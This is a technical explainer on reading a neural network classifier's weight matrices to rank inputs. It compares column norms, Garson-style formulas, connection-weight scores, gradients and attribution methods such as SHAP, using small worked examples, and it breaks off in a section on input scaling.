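# Reading Weight Matrices to Explain Which Inputs Drive a Binary Classifier

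## Weight matrices, how they are drawn, and what it means for an input to drive a decision

A binary classifier is a program that sorts cases into two classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, or loans that will be repaid and loans that won't. It takes a list of numbers describing the case (the inputs) and returns a probability for one of the two classes. If the classifier is a neural network, what it has learned from past cases is stored in tables of numbers, mostly weights. Anyone who has the file can print those tables, colour them in and look for the inputs with the largest numbers. This is about the easiest way to explain a classifier, since it needs no data and no further runs of the network. How well it explains the classifier depends on how the weights combine into a decision and on what it means for an input to "drive" that decision.

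### From one weight per input to a weight matrix

The simplest case is logistic regression, which has no hidden parts. It multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the products and adds a constant $b$, the bias. The result is the logit:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

A fixed curve, $p = 1/(1+e^{-f(x)})$, turns the logit into a probability. A logit of zero gives 50%, so with a threshold of 50% the sign of the logit determines the class. Raising $x_i$ by one unit while the other inputs stay fixed adds $w_i$ to the logit, whatever the starting values, and multiplies the odds by $e^{w_i}$. A weight of 0.7 therefore roughly doubles the odds. A bar chart of the weights, with one bar per input, shows every parameter in the model except the bias.

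Nuclear TALENT's *Data Analysis and Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes, presents neural networks as natural and more powerful extensions of logistic regression. The extension consists of hidden units between the inputs and the logit. Each hidden unit is a small weighted sum of its own, followed by a nonlinear function, here the ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones by zero:

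$$h_k = \max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_i W_{ki}\,x_i\Big), \qquad f(x) = c + \sum_k v_k h_k$$

The numbers $W_{ki}$ form the weight matrix $W$, with one row per hidden unit and one column per input. The $v_k$ are the output weights, and $c$ is the output's bias. Deeper networks repeat the step: as Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2022), in *NeuralSens*, write it, every unit sums the weighted outputs of the layer before, adds a bias and applies its activation function. (Some software stores the table the other way round, with a row for each input, so it is worth checking which way a given picture runs.)

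With a hidden layer, no single number is "the weight of input 1" any more. An input has a whole column of weights, and each of them matters only through its hidden unit. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and these numbers:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b_1 = b_2 = 0, \quad v_1 = v_2 = 1, \quad c = -0.5$$

For the case $x = (1, 1)$, the sums are 1 and −3. The ReLU sets the second unit to zero, so the logit is 0.5 and the probability is 62%. The largest weight by magnitude in the matrix, −4, has no effect on this case. For $x = (-1, 1)$, the sums are −3 and 5, so the first unit is zero and the logit is 4.5. Although the matrix is the same in both cases, a small rise in $x_1$ raises the logit in the first and lowers it in the second.

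### Ways of drawing the weights

The simplest way to draw $W$ is as a heat map, a grid with one coloured cell per weight. Heat maps are good for showing patterns that run along a whole row or column, such as an input whose weights are all close to zero. *NNVA* (2019), a visual analysis tool for a simulation of yeast cells, draws its network's first weight matrix this way, with 35 input parameters against 1,024 hidden units. Few patterns stand out among the 35,840 cells in their original order, so viewers can click to sort each input's weights in ascending order and compare how widely the weights spread for different inputs. After sorting, cells that line up across inputs no longer belong to the same hidden unit.

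When the inputs are pixels, each hidden unit has one weight per pixel, so its row of $W$ is better drawn as an image with the same shape as the input. *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST*, a tutorial from the widely used Python library scikit-learn, trains a network with 50 hidden units on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits and draws the weights of 16 units as small grey pictures. The pictures share one colour scale, because otherwise a unit with tiny weights would look as strong as any other. The tutorial uses them mainly to diagnose training, a modest purpose that they can serve. Patternless weights may belong to units that the network never used, and very large weights may mean that regularisation (a penalty on large weights) was too weak or the learning rate too high.

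*The effects of cavitation position on the velocity of a laser-induced microjet* (2023) reshapes the weight rows of five hidden units into images and reads one unit's positive weights as "Fast" features and its negative weights as "Slow" ones. It justifies this by saying that weights represent the importance of an input signal, which is the assumption in dispute. What the colours mean also depends on the unit's output weight $v_k$. If $v_k$ pushes the logit towards "Slow", the unit's positive weights mark "Slow" features.

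The third common picture shows the network itself, as dots joined by lines. In a neural interpretation diagram, which Pizarroso and colleagues credit to Özesmi and Özesmi (1999), the colour of each line shows the sign of the weight and the thickness shows its size. Beck's *NeuralNetTools* describes an R package that draws such diagrams. By default, positive weights are black lines and negative weights are grey, according to the package's guide on CRAN, the R software archive. The package also computes the Garson and connection-weight scores, which summarise the weights as one number per input.

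Unlike a heat map of $W$, the diagram also shows the output weights, so a reader can trace a path from an input through a hidden unit to the logit. Teaching tools use it for that reason. TensorFlow Playground, the subject of *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (2017), uses the same colours and line thicknesses, and adds a small heat map to each unit showing how it responds across the whole range of inputs. Much of the explanation comes from these heat maps, which are possible because the Playground has only two basic inputs, one for each axis. *NeuroViz* (2026), a tool that animates training, can also scale its lines by weight, and is described as giving immediate feedback on "which connections carry the most influence".

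The promise is too strong because a line's thickness shows only its weight, while the signal it carries is the weight times the value at its start. A thick line from an input that is zero therefore carries nothing. Pizarroso and colleagues also point out that most networks have too many connections for the diagram to be legible. The small digit network above would need 39,200 lines for its first layer alone.

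### Weights between hidden layers

All three pictures rely on the viewer knowing what each input is. A column of $W$ corresponds to, for example, "income" or the top-left pixel. Hidden units have no such labels, so a reader can't interpret a weight of 0.8 from unit 17 to unit 42 in the next layer without knowing what makes those units respond.

*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares a network's weights to the compiled instructions of a computer program. An engineer trying to understand such a program must first work out what each stored value represents and name it. In place of names, the paper uses feature visualisation, which generates an image to represent what a unit responds to. In the image classifier InceptionV1, such images of the units below one unit show that its incoming weights make it respond to windows above wheels, so it is a car detector. First-layer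 weights in image networks can be understood without feature visualisation because they connect directly to the red, green and blue of the picture.

How much this helps is debatable. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) accepts that drawing weights can make sense for linear models but finds it uninformative for most networks. It also objects that feature visualisations can themselves be hard to interpret, which only moves the difficulty from the weights to the features. The objection is fair, but a generated image of a wheel is still easier to discuss than the number 0.8 on its own.

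Multiplying adjacent weight matrices gives a direct table of weights from early units to late ones, skipping the anonymous units between them, but the product can hide inputs that matter. Voss and colleagues, who often use such products under the name "expanded weights", report an example from InceptionV1. Some of its units detect boundaries between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on, by adding up two kinds of detector, one for each direction. Fine texture at a given spot excites one kind and inhibits the other, so the two paths cancel in the product, even though fine texture there strongly affects the boundary detector. The same thing happens in a network with one input and two hidden ReLU units. If the input weights are 1 and −1 and both output weights are 1, the output is the absolute value of the input, but the product of the weight matrices is $1 - 1 = 0$.

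The problem is milder in a classifier with a single hidden layer, because the inputs have names, the output is the logit, and only the hidden units are unlabeled.

### Sensitivity, contribution and information

Suppose the picture is clear and one input stands out. What has it been shown to do? "This input drives the decision" can mean at least three things:

- sensitivity: the logit would move a lot if the input changed a little;
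- contribution: the input accounts for a large part of the logit in this particular case;
- information: knowing the input helps to predict the true label.

Even in a linear model, sensitivity and contribution can rank the inputs differently. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a formula for the capital that two investments yield after ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. For deciding where to put the next dollar, the weights are the right guide, and they favour $x_2$ by almost ten to one. But if the investor has put \$100,000 into $x_1$ and \$1,000 into $x_2$, the first investment supplies \$105,000 of the final \$115,000 and the second supplies \$10,000. It is correct both that $x_2$ ranks first by sensitivity and that $x_1$ ranks first by contribution.

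With a nonlinear function, an input can contribute nothing to the output even though the output is sensitive to it, and the reverse can also happen. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) uses the example of $\sin(x_1) + \cos(x_2)$ at the point where both inputs are zero. The output is 1 and comes entirely from the cosine, yet a small change in $x_2$ would leave the output almost unchanged, while a small change in $x_1$ would move it. Sensitivities, including raw weights, are in units of output per unit of input, whereas contributions are in units of output.

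Whether an input is informative depends on the world that produced the data, and a classifier may ignore an informative input or rely on an uninformative one. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines an input as functionally irrelevant if the model's output never changes with it, which depends only on the model, and as statistically irrelevant if it is independent of the label, which depends only on the data. The paper lists two further senses, in which an input is irrelevant if it does not improve the best prediction that a given class of models can reach, or if changing it in reality would not change the outcome. Neither weights nor a network's responses can establish this last, causal kind of irrelevance without further assumptions about how the data arose.

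Within the statistical sense, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, distinguish the information an input carries on its own from what it adds once the other inputs are known. A doctor may want to know which biomarkers are associated with a disease, or whether one more blood test would add anything to the rest, and the answers can differ. A marker that is a noisy copy of another is informative alone but adds nothing once the original is known. The reverse happens when the label is 1 exactly if two coin tosses differ. Neither toss alone helps predict the label, but together they determine it.

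In another example from Ewald and colleagues, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are identical copies of a random number unrelated to the label, and the model computes $x_1 - x_2$. The weights are 1 and −1, so the output is as sensitive to each input as it would be in a model where both mattered. But the output is zero on every real case, and neither input carries any information about the label.

Which sense applies depends on who is asking. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) contrasts an engineer checking a model with a scientist studying a disease. If several correlated genes carry the same information, the scientist should count them as equally important, whereas the engineer wants to know which of them the model uses. The distinction also matters legally and ethically. A lender who removes applicants' sex from the inputs makes it functionally irrelevant. Demographic parity, a fairness criterion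 that Raskutti and colleagues express in the same terms, requires the prediction to be statistically independent of sex. The model can still fail this requirement if another input, such as occupation, acts as a proxy for sex.

### Attribution methods in brief

Attribution methods score the inputs by running or differentiating the network on actual cases. The simplest is the gradient, $\partial f(x)/\partial x_i$, which measures how sensitive the output is to $x_i$ in one case. In logistic regression it equals the weight $w_i$ everywhere. In the one-layer ReLU network it is the sum of $v_k W_{ki}$ over the hidden units that are switched on, which is why the gradient for $x_1$ in the small example changes from 2 to −4 between the two cases. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) calls plain gradients unsuitable for explaining individual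 predictions. In its regression example, they gave the inputs with linear effects a score of about one, regardless of how much those inputs added to the prediction.

Gradient times input, $x_i \cdot \partial f(x)/\partial x_i$, aims at contribution instead. For a linear model it gives the sums from the investment example. For curved functions it can fail badly, because it uses the slope at a single point. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) describes a function that climbs from 0 to 1 and is flat beyond $x = 1$. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the input gets no credit for a rise that it alone produced. Integrated gradients, the method which that paper proposes, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline case $x'$ to the actual one:

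$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of zero, the score is now 1, as it should be. The scores for all inputs add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

SHAP starts from a different idea. It reveals the inputs to the model one after another and records how much the output changes when input $i$ arrives, averaged over all possible orders. With $n$ inputs in the set $N$,

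$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f_{S\cup\{i\}}(x) - f_S(x)\big]$$

where $f_S(x)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ are known. Even on the two-unit network, SHAP and integrated gradients part ways. For the case $(1,1)$ with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients credits the inputs with 2 and −1, and SHAP with 1 and 0. Both pairs add up to the same total. The second input lowers the logit when $x_1$ is present and raises it when $x_1$ is absent, and SHAP averages the two.

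An absent input can be defined in more than one way. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish replacing it with values drawn from reference cases, regardless of the known inputs, from replacing it with values that are plausible given the known inputs. The two methods agree in general only if the inputs are independent. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) connects this choice to the engineer and the scientist. In one of its tests, the label depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. SHAP with replacements drawn regardless of the known inputs recovered more of the 40 when the linear model spread its weight over correlated genes than when the model kept only a few. The attribution therefore reflected how the model distributed its weight as well as which genes determined the label.

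The choice of baseline matters just as much. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* subtracted 1 from every pixel of its images and adjusted the first layer's biases so that the network's predictions stayed the same. The weights and the gradient did not change, but the attributions from gradient times input and integrated gradients became very different. Gradient times input assigns nothing to a pixel whose value is zero, as does integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline, and the shift changed which pixels were zero. Reading weights avoids this problem only because weights don't measure how much each input contributes to a prediction.

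Permutation importance, unlike the others, uses the true labels $Y$. It shuffles one input across the cases, which gives a scrambled version $\tilde X_i$, and measures how much the average error, or loss $L$, grows:

$$PI_i = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(\tilde X_i, X_{-i}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big]$$

Here $X_{-i}$ stands for all the other inputs. The score often works as a measure of information, but Ewald and colleagues show that it need not be one. In their example of the two identical copies, shuffling one copy destroys the cancellation and triples the squared error, so an input independent of the label gets a positive score.

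For a linear model, most of these differences vanish. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that any attribution satisfying a few common axioms must then equal gradient times input, which is the weight times the input's value. For a nonlinear network, the scores depend mainly on which question the method answers. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to forecast a three-variable chaotic system whose equations are known. Although the network was almost perfectly accurate, the correlation between gradients and scores of the gradient-times-input type was between −0.08 and 0.02 with signs included, and at most 0.35 when only sizes were compared. Scores computed from the equations, without the network, fell into the same groups. A disagreement between a ranking by weights and a ranking by SHAP therefore does not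 by itself show that either is wrong, because a weight is closer to a sensitivity and a SHAP value is a contribution.

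## Formulas that turn weight matrices into a ranking of inputs

In logistic regression, ranking the inputs means sorting the bars of a chart. With hidden units, someone first has to decide how to reduce each input's column of weights to one number. Several formulas do this, and they don't always put the same input first. A network small enough to check by hand shows why. It has three inputs, two ReLU units and no biases, and its weights are

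$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v = (1, -2)$$

so that the logit is

$$f(x) = \max(0,\; 2x_1 + x_2) \;-\; 2\max(0,\; x_1 - x_2 + x_3)$$

All three inputs have the same scale here, which real inputs often don't.

### Column norm

The simplest score for an input is the length of its column vector in the weight matrix, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

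$$N_i = \sqrt{\sum_k W_{ki}^2}$$

Input 1 has the column (2, 1), so its norm is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. Inputs 2 and 3 have norms of 1.41 and 1. Some people add up the absolute weights instead, which gives 3, 2 and 1, the same order. The two methods can rank inputs differently because squaring favours columns with one dominant weight. For example, the column (3, 0) has a larger norm than (2, 2), 3 compared with 2.83, but a smaller sum, 3 compared with 4.

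Both versions use only the first layer's weights. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) points out that large input weights don't make an input important if the weights in later layers are small. In the three-input network, the second unit's output weight is twice the size of the first unit's, but the column norm doesn't include this difference. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its output weight also changes the norm, although the network's output stays the same.

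### Two formulas called Garson's

The best-known method that includes the output weights comes from a 1991 article by Garson, and Goh modified the method in 1995, according to *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018). Later papers that cite Garson give at least two different formulas.

Mendez, Broadhurst and Reinke (2020), in *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks*, apply one of them to a two-class network for data on metabolites, the small molecules in a biological sample. The calculation has three steps. Multiply the absolute weight from input $i$ to hidden unit $k$ by the absolute output weight of that unit. Divide the product by the total of such products for the same unit. Then add up the results over all hidden units:

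$$G_i = \sum_k \frac{|W_{ki}\,v_k|}{\sum_j |W_{kj}\,v_k|} = \sum_k \frac{|W_{ki}|}{\sum_j |W_{kj}|}$$

The second form follows because the magnitude of the output weight, $|v_k|$, is a factor of the numerator and of every term in the denominator, so it cancels. A hidden unit with an output weight of 0.001 therefore counts exactly as much as one with an output weight of 100.

In the three-input network, the first hidden unit's absolute weights are 2, 1 and 0, so the inputs' shares of that unit are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The second unit's absolute weights are 1, 1 and 1, so each input's share is 1/3. Adding each input's shares across the units gives 1, 2/3 and 1/3, and dividing by the number of hidden units, 2, gives overall shares of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17.

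The same cancellation occurs in the formula printed in *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks in the time series forecasting* (2021), which deals with radon levels in an underground laboratory. It also occurs in the R package NeuralNetTools, whose code for *Variable importance using Garson's algorithm* multiplies by the absolute output weights and then divides by each hidden unit's total. The package has about 4,900 downloads a month, according to R's documentation site, and a newer package, kindling, reuses the function.

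Mendez and colleagues suggest counting an input as important if its Garson score is above the average. But with $K$ hidden units and $M$ inputs, that average is always $K/M$, whatever the network has learned. Unless all the scores are equal, some inputs will be above it even in a network trained on noise. The confidence intervals they also compute, by retraining on resampled data, are a better safeguard against this.

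The other formula divides first and multiplies afterwards, so the output weights stay in. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment*, call it simply the Garson equation:

$$G'_i = \frac{\sum_k \dfrac{|W_{ki}|}{\sum_j |W_{kj}|}\,|v_k|}{\sum_k |v_k|}$$

Now the second unit counts double, and the shares become 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22. The order is unchanged, but input 3's share rises because it affects the output only through the second unit. Luo and colleagues had to keep the output weights because their network predicts glucose and phenolic compounds from one shared hidden layer, and only the output weights distinguish the two. The formula in which these weights cancel would have given each input the same score for glucose as for phenolic compounds.

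Including the output weights can also change which input ranks first. In *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2019) trained a network with six hidden units to predict how fast a pair of enzymes removes a dye from the ratio of the two enzymes, the dye concentration and the product concentration. Without output weights, the dye concentration ranks first with 52%, and the enzyme ratio has 21%. With them, the ratio ranks first with 55%, the figure reported in the paper's abstract, and the dye concentration has 38%. The ranking changes because, in the published weights, one hidden unit holds 90% of the total absolute output weight, and the enzyme ratio accounts for 60% of the absolute weight coming into that unit.

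Ding and colleagues are unusual in printing both formulas and explaining the cancellation. They treat the cancelling version as Garson's original and the other as a modification. Someone who reads elsewhere that a ranking "used Garson's algorithm" can't tell whether it used either of these formulas, or which one. Pizarroso and colleagues describe another variant in words. It adds up the absolute products $|W_{ki} v_k|$ over the hidden units and scales the result only at the end, without dividing separately for each unit. This again gives 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22, because both rows of $W$ have the same absolute total. If the first row were (4, 2, 0), this variant would give 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, whereas the result of the formula that Luo and colleagues print would not change.

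*Modeling the relationship between residents’ happiness and human settlement quality* (Hu, Song and Peng, 2026) gives a formula that matches none of these. It sums the absolute values of the weights, written as each weight times its sign, and divides by a term built from the squared weights. It uses no output weights. The sum runs over the inputs to one hidden unit, so it gives one number per hidden unit, but the paper presents that number as one input's contribution. If the sum runs over the hidden units instead and the denominator is the sum of squares, the three inputs get 0.6, 1 and 1, which puts input 1 last. If the denominator is the square root of that sum, they get 1.34, 1.41 and 1, which puts input 2 first.

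The paper's results may still come from one of the usual formulas. Its published importances, which range from 25.6% for health and comfort to 6.9% for innovation, add up to 100%. The printed formula doesn't ensure that total, so the computation must have included at least one further step. But a reader can't reproduce the ranking from the printed formula, and the paper bases priorities for city planning on that ranking.

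| Formula under Garson's name | Where it appears | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of each unit; output weights cancel | Mendez and colleagues; NeuralNetTools; Ding and colleagues ("original") | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Shares of each unit, times output weight | Luo and colleagues; Ding and colleagues ("modified") | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Absolute products, scaled at the end | Pizarroso and colleagues, in words | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
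| Absolute weights over squared weights, summed over units | adapted from Hu and colleagues | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

### Connection-weight score

The Garson formulas discard the signs of the weights. The connection-weight score, which Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, tested on simulated data and found to do best, keeps them. For each path from an input through a hidden unit to the output, multiply the two weights, and then add up the paths:

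$$C_i = \sum_k v_k W_{ki}$$

In the three-input network this gives

- input 1: $1 \cdot 2 + (-2) \cdot 1 = 0$
- input 2: $1 \cdot 1 + (-2)\cdot(-1) = 3$
- input 3: $1 \cdot 0 + (-2) \cdot 1 = -2$

Input 1 has the largest column norm and the largest share in both of the main Garson formulas. Here it comes last by size, with a score of exactly zero, because its path through the first unit raises the logit by as much as its path through the second lowers it. (The bar chart that NeuralNetTools draws sorts the scores with their signs, so input 1 would stand in the middle, between −2 and 3.)

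The score extends easily to several hidden layers. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, describe it as working backwards from the output. The units in the last hidden layer start with their output weights as scores. Each unit in the layer below then gets the sum of the scores above it, each multiplied by the connecting weight, and so on down to the inputs. For $L$ hidden layers with weight matrices $W^{(1)}, \dots, W^{(L)}$, this amounts to one matrix product:

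$$C = v^\top\, W^{(L)} \cdots W^{(2)}\, W^{(1)}$$

One example in NeuralNetTools' *Variable importance using connection weights* is a network with hidden layers of 5, 7 and 6 units, which has 210 paths from each input to the output. The product of the weight matrices sums over all these paths without listing them. NeuralNetTools' Garson function supports only a single hidden layer. According to *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, Gedeon proposed a similar method for deeper networks in 1997, using only the weights from the inputs to the first two hidden layers for simplicity and speed.

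For connection weights too, the actual calculation can differ from its published description. Ding and colleagues print the formula with absolute values around each weight, but they report scores of 28.01, 10.16 and −3.64, and a sum of absolute values can't be negative. Recomputing the scores from their published weights shows that they used the signed formula. According to the NeuralNetTools help text, the function adds the weights of any direct connections from inputs to output to the score. The code adds them to a variable it doesn't return, so the reported scores leave them out.

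The connection-weight score is exact for a network without nonlinear functions. Mendez and colleagues show this by multiplying out the weights. If the hidden units only add up their inputs, the network is a linear model with coefficients $v^\top W$. They then use the same product for a network with nonlinear hidden units, where it is no longer exact. How large the error can be depends on the slopes of the nonlinear functions, which the score leaves out along with the biases.

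### The gradient as weights times slopes

The gradient restores the omitted slopes. Pizarroso and colleagues derive it with the chain rule, which multiplies the rates of change along a path. In the derivation, $z_k$ is the weighted sum in hidden unit $k$, including the bias, and $\varphi$ is the unit's nonlinear function.

1. If $x_i$ rises a little, $z_k$ changes at the rate $W_{ki}$.
2. If $z_k$ rises a little, the unit's output changes at the rate $\varphi'(z_k)$, the slope of the function at that point.
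3. If the unit's output rises a little, the logit changes at the rate $v_k$.

Multiplying the three rates and adding up the hidden units gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_k v_k\,\varphi'(z_k)\,W_{ki}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \nabla f(x) = W^\top D(x)\, v$$

where $D(x)$ is a matrix with the slopes on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With more layers, a matrix of slopes stands between each pair of neighbouring weight matrices:

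$$\nabla f(x) = W^{(1)\top} D^{(1)}(x)\; W^{(2)\top} D^{(2)}(x) \cdots W^{(L)\top} D^{(L)}(x)\; v$$

If every slope is 1, all the $D$ matrices vanish from the product and what remains is the connection-weight score. A ReLU has a slope of 1 when its sum is positive and 0 when it is negative. (At exactly zero it has a kink and no slope.) So for a ReLU network, the connection-weight score is the gradient in a case that switches every hidden unit on. The three-input network has four combinations:

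| Units switched on | Example case | Logit | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | (0, 3, −2) |
| First only | (1, 2, 0) | 4 | (2, 1, 0) |
| Second only | (−1, 1, 3) | −2 | (−2, 2, −2) |
| Neither | (−1, 0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

The ranking reverses because the effect of input 1 depends on which units are on. When both are on, its two effects cancel and a small change in it doesn't move the logit, as its connection-weight score suggests. When only the first unit is on, input 1 is the most influential of the three. When only the second is on, input 1 matters as much as the others and pushes the logit in the opposite direction from when only the first is on. Each ranking is defensible for some cases, but the weights alone don't show how common those cases are.

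The innsight package has an option to multiply the connection-weight scores by the input values, which makes the scores specific to a case but doesn't solve the problem. For the input (1, 2, 0), this gives 0, 6 and 0, which add up to 6, while the logit is 4. Gradient times input gives 2, 2 and 0, which add up to the logit.

### What absolute values and signed sums get wrong

The usual objection to the Garson score is that it ignores cancellation. Because it uses absolute values, it may mislead when paths with opposite signs offset each other. NeuralNetTools' help text gives this as a reason to prefer connection weights. In the three-input network, the Garson score ranks input 1 as most important, even though input 1 has no local effect when both units are on. That ranking would mislead a user whose cases mostly switch both units on.

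Absolute values do have a precise meaning, however, if the output weights stay in and nobody divides by each unit's total. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, take inspiration from Garson and multiply the absolute weight matrices of successive layers together. They prove that the result is an upper limit on the size of the gradient, provided that no activation function has a slope steeper than 1, which is true of the ReLU. For a single hidden layer,

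$$\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right| \;\le\; \sum_k |v_k|\,|W_{ki}|$$

since a sum can't exceed the sum of its terms' absolute values. For the three inputs the limits are 4, 3 and 2. Inputs 2 and 3 reach theirs when both units are on. Input 1 never gets beyond 2, because its two paths always work against each other, so the input with the highest limit is not the one with the steepest actual effect. Tsang and colleagues use the limit to estimate how strongly hidden units can influence the output, as part of a search for inputs that act jointly, which is a more cautious use than ranking the inputs. A small limit is informative, since it shows that the input can't have much local effect anywhere. A large one leaves the matter open.

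Signed sums have the opposite fault, because they let paths cancel even when those paths are never open at the same time. In the absolute-value network described earlier, the two units are never on together, yet their paths cancel to give a connection-weight score of zero. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* predicts that scores made from weights will do worse in deeper networks, because a unit's outgoing weights don't reflect its importance when the unit is inactive. For example, if each ReLU were on in half the cases, independently of the others, a path through three hidden layers would be open in one case in eight, but the matrix product would still count it in full.

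Biases make this worse, because they determine when a unit is on. Suppose the second unit in the three-input network had a bias of −100. For inputs of ordinary size it would never switch on, and the gradient would be (2, 1, 0) whenever the first unit was on. $W$ and $v$ would be unchanged, so the connection-weight scores would still be 0, 3 and −2.

The dye network seems to be a real example. Its connection-weight score for the dye concentration is positive, at 10.16, which should mean that more dye speeds up the process. But when Ding and colleagues varied the inputs, the network's predicted efficiency fell as the dye concentration rose. Most of the positive score comes from the hidden unit with 90% of the output weight. With all inputs in the middle of their ranges, the sum in that unit is 5.02. The S-shaped functions common in such networks are almost flat there, so the unit works like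 a constant in that range. Its output weight of 12.85 and the output bias of −12.54 nearly cancel, which fits this reading. The connection-weight score still counts the unit at full strength, and so does the Garson formula with output weights, which ranked the enzyme ratio first.

*Skeletonization*, a late-1980s paper by Mozer and Smolensky on trimming networks, lists several reasons why a unit with large outgoing weights may have little impact. Its effects may cancel out, the units it feeds into may be near saturation (the flat part of their activation curve), those units' own outgoing weights may be small, or the unit may be so nearly constant that a bias could replace it. Only cancellation and small later weights can be detected from the weights alone.

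### Averaging derivatives over the data

Derivatives answer both objections. They keep the signs, and they let paths cancel only in cases where the paths are open together. Pizarroso and colleagues prefer them to Garson's and Olden's methods for this reason. Their R package, NeuralSens, computes the gradient for every case in a dataset, usually the training data, and summarises the $N$ values for each input in three ways: the mean, the standard deviation, and the root of the mean square,

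$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x^{(n)})\right)^2}$$

Using the mean gradient alone would bring the cancellation back. Suppose the three-input network is applied to a population in which half of the cases activate both units, a quarter activate only the first and a quarter only the second. The mean gradient for input 1 is then zero, because the 2s and −2s balance. Its standard deviation is 1.41, which shows that the input affects the output in different directions for different cases. The root mean square gradients for the three inputs are 1.41, 2.40 and 1.73, so input 1 ranks last, as it does with connection weights.

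In another population, 80% of the cases might switch on only the first unit, 10% both units, and 10% only the second. The root mean squares would then be 1.90, 1.45 and 0.89, and input 1 would rank first, as it does with the column norm. Because the network has the same weights in both populations, no formula that uses only the weights can give the right order for both.

Averaging derivatives requires a set of representative cases, whereas a column norm or a connection-weight score can be computed quickly from the weight file alone. The computing time grows with the size of the network and of the dataset, and the inputs need a common scale, since a derivative is per unit of input. For a binary classifier, one can use the derivative of either the logit or the probability $p$. The derivative of $p$ equals the derivative of the logit times $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and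 about 0.01 at 99%. This factor is the same for all inputs, so it doesn't affect their order in a single case, but an average of the probability derivative over many cases mostly reflects those with $p$ near 50%.

Koenen and Wright note that derivatives also fluctuate or change abruptly in strongly nonlinear networks. In the three-input network, they change abruptly whenever a unit switches on or off. One remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over copies of a case with a little random noise added. Two networks can also make nearly the same predictions but have different derivatives. Adding $0.01\sin(100x)$ to an output changes it by at most 0.01 but changes its slope by as much as 1. Pizarroso and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that as long as a network predicts precisely enough, its derivatives will be the same whatever its structure and training.

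Even a well-behaved derivative may not measure what the user wants to know. Mozer and Smolensky trained networks with four inputs, A to D, and a single hidden unit on a task in which A alone determines the right answer, while B and C are only correlated with it. The weights from A, B, C and D into the hidden unit averaged 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01 over 100 networks. With one hidden unit, every main formula in this section ranks the inputs in the same order by magnitude, and so does the gradient, which equals these weights times a common factor. The Garson shares of B, C and D add up to 40%. But when Mozer and Smolensky measured how much the training error grew if they removed an input, they got 5.36 for A and next to nothing for the others. This fits the sizes of the weights, because every input is either −1 or 1, so B, C and D together can shift the hidden unit's sum by at most 2.07 in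 either direction, while A always shifts it by 3.15. A therefore determines the sign of the sum unless there is a sizeable bias.

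## Comparing weights on inputs measured on different scales

In Mozer and Smolensky's task, every input was either −1 or 1, so a larger weight meant a larger effect on the hidden unit. Most real inputs are measured in units such as years, dollars or millimetres. The size of a weight then depends partly on the chosen unit of measurement, which doesn't affect how the classifier behaves.

### What a change of units does

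Suppose a logistic regression includes age in years, with a weight of 0.05. Age affects the logit only through the product of the two numbers. Recording it in months multiplies the input by 12, and dividing the weight by 12 keeps the product the same. For a 40-year-old,

$$0.05 \times 40 \;=\; \frac{0.05}{12} \times 480 \;=\; 2$$

If a model gives age in years a weight of 0.05, converting age to months and dividing the weight by 12 leaves every logit, probability and class unchanged, but the bar for age in a chart of the weights shrinks to a twelfth of its length. With age in centuries, the equivalent weight would be 5. If the model also has a yes/no input (1 for yes, 0 for no) with a weight of 0.6, age ranks below it when measured in years and above it when measured in centuries.

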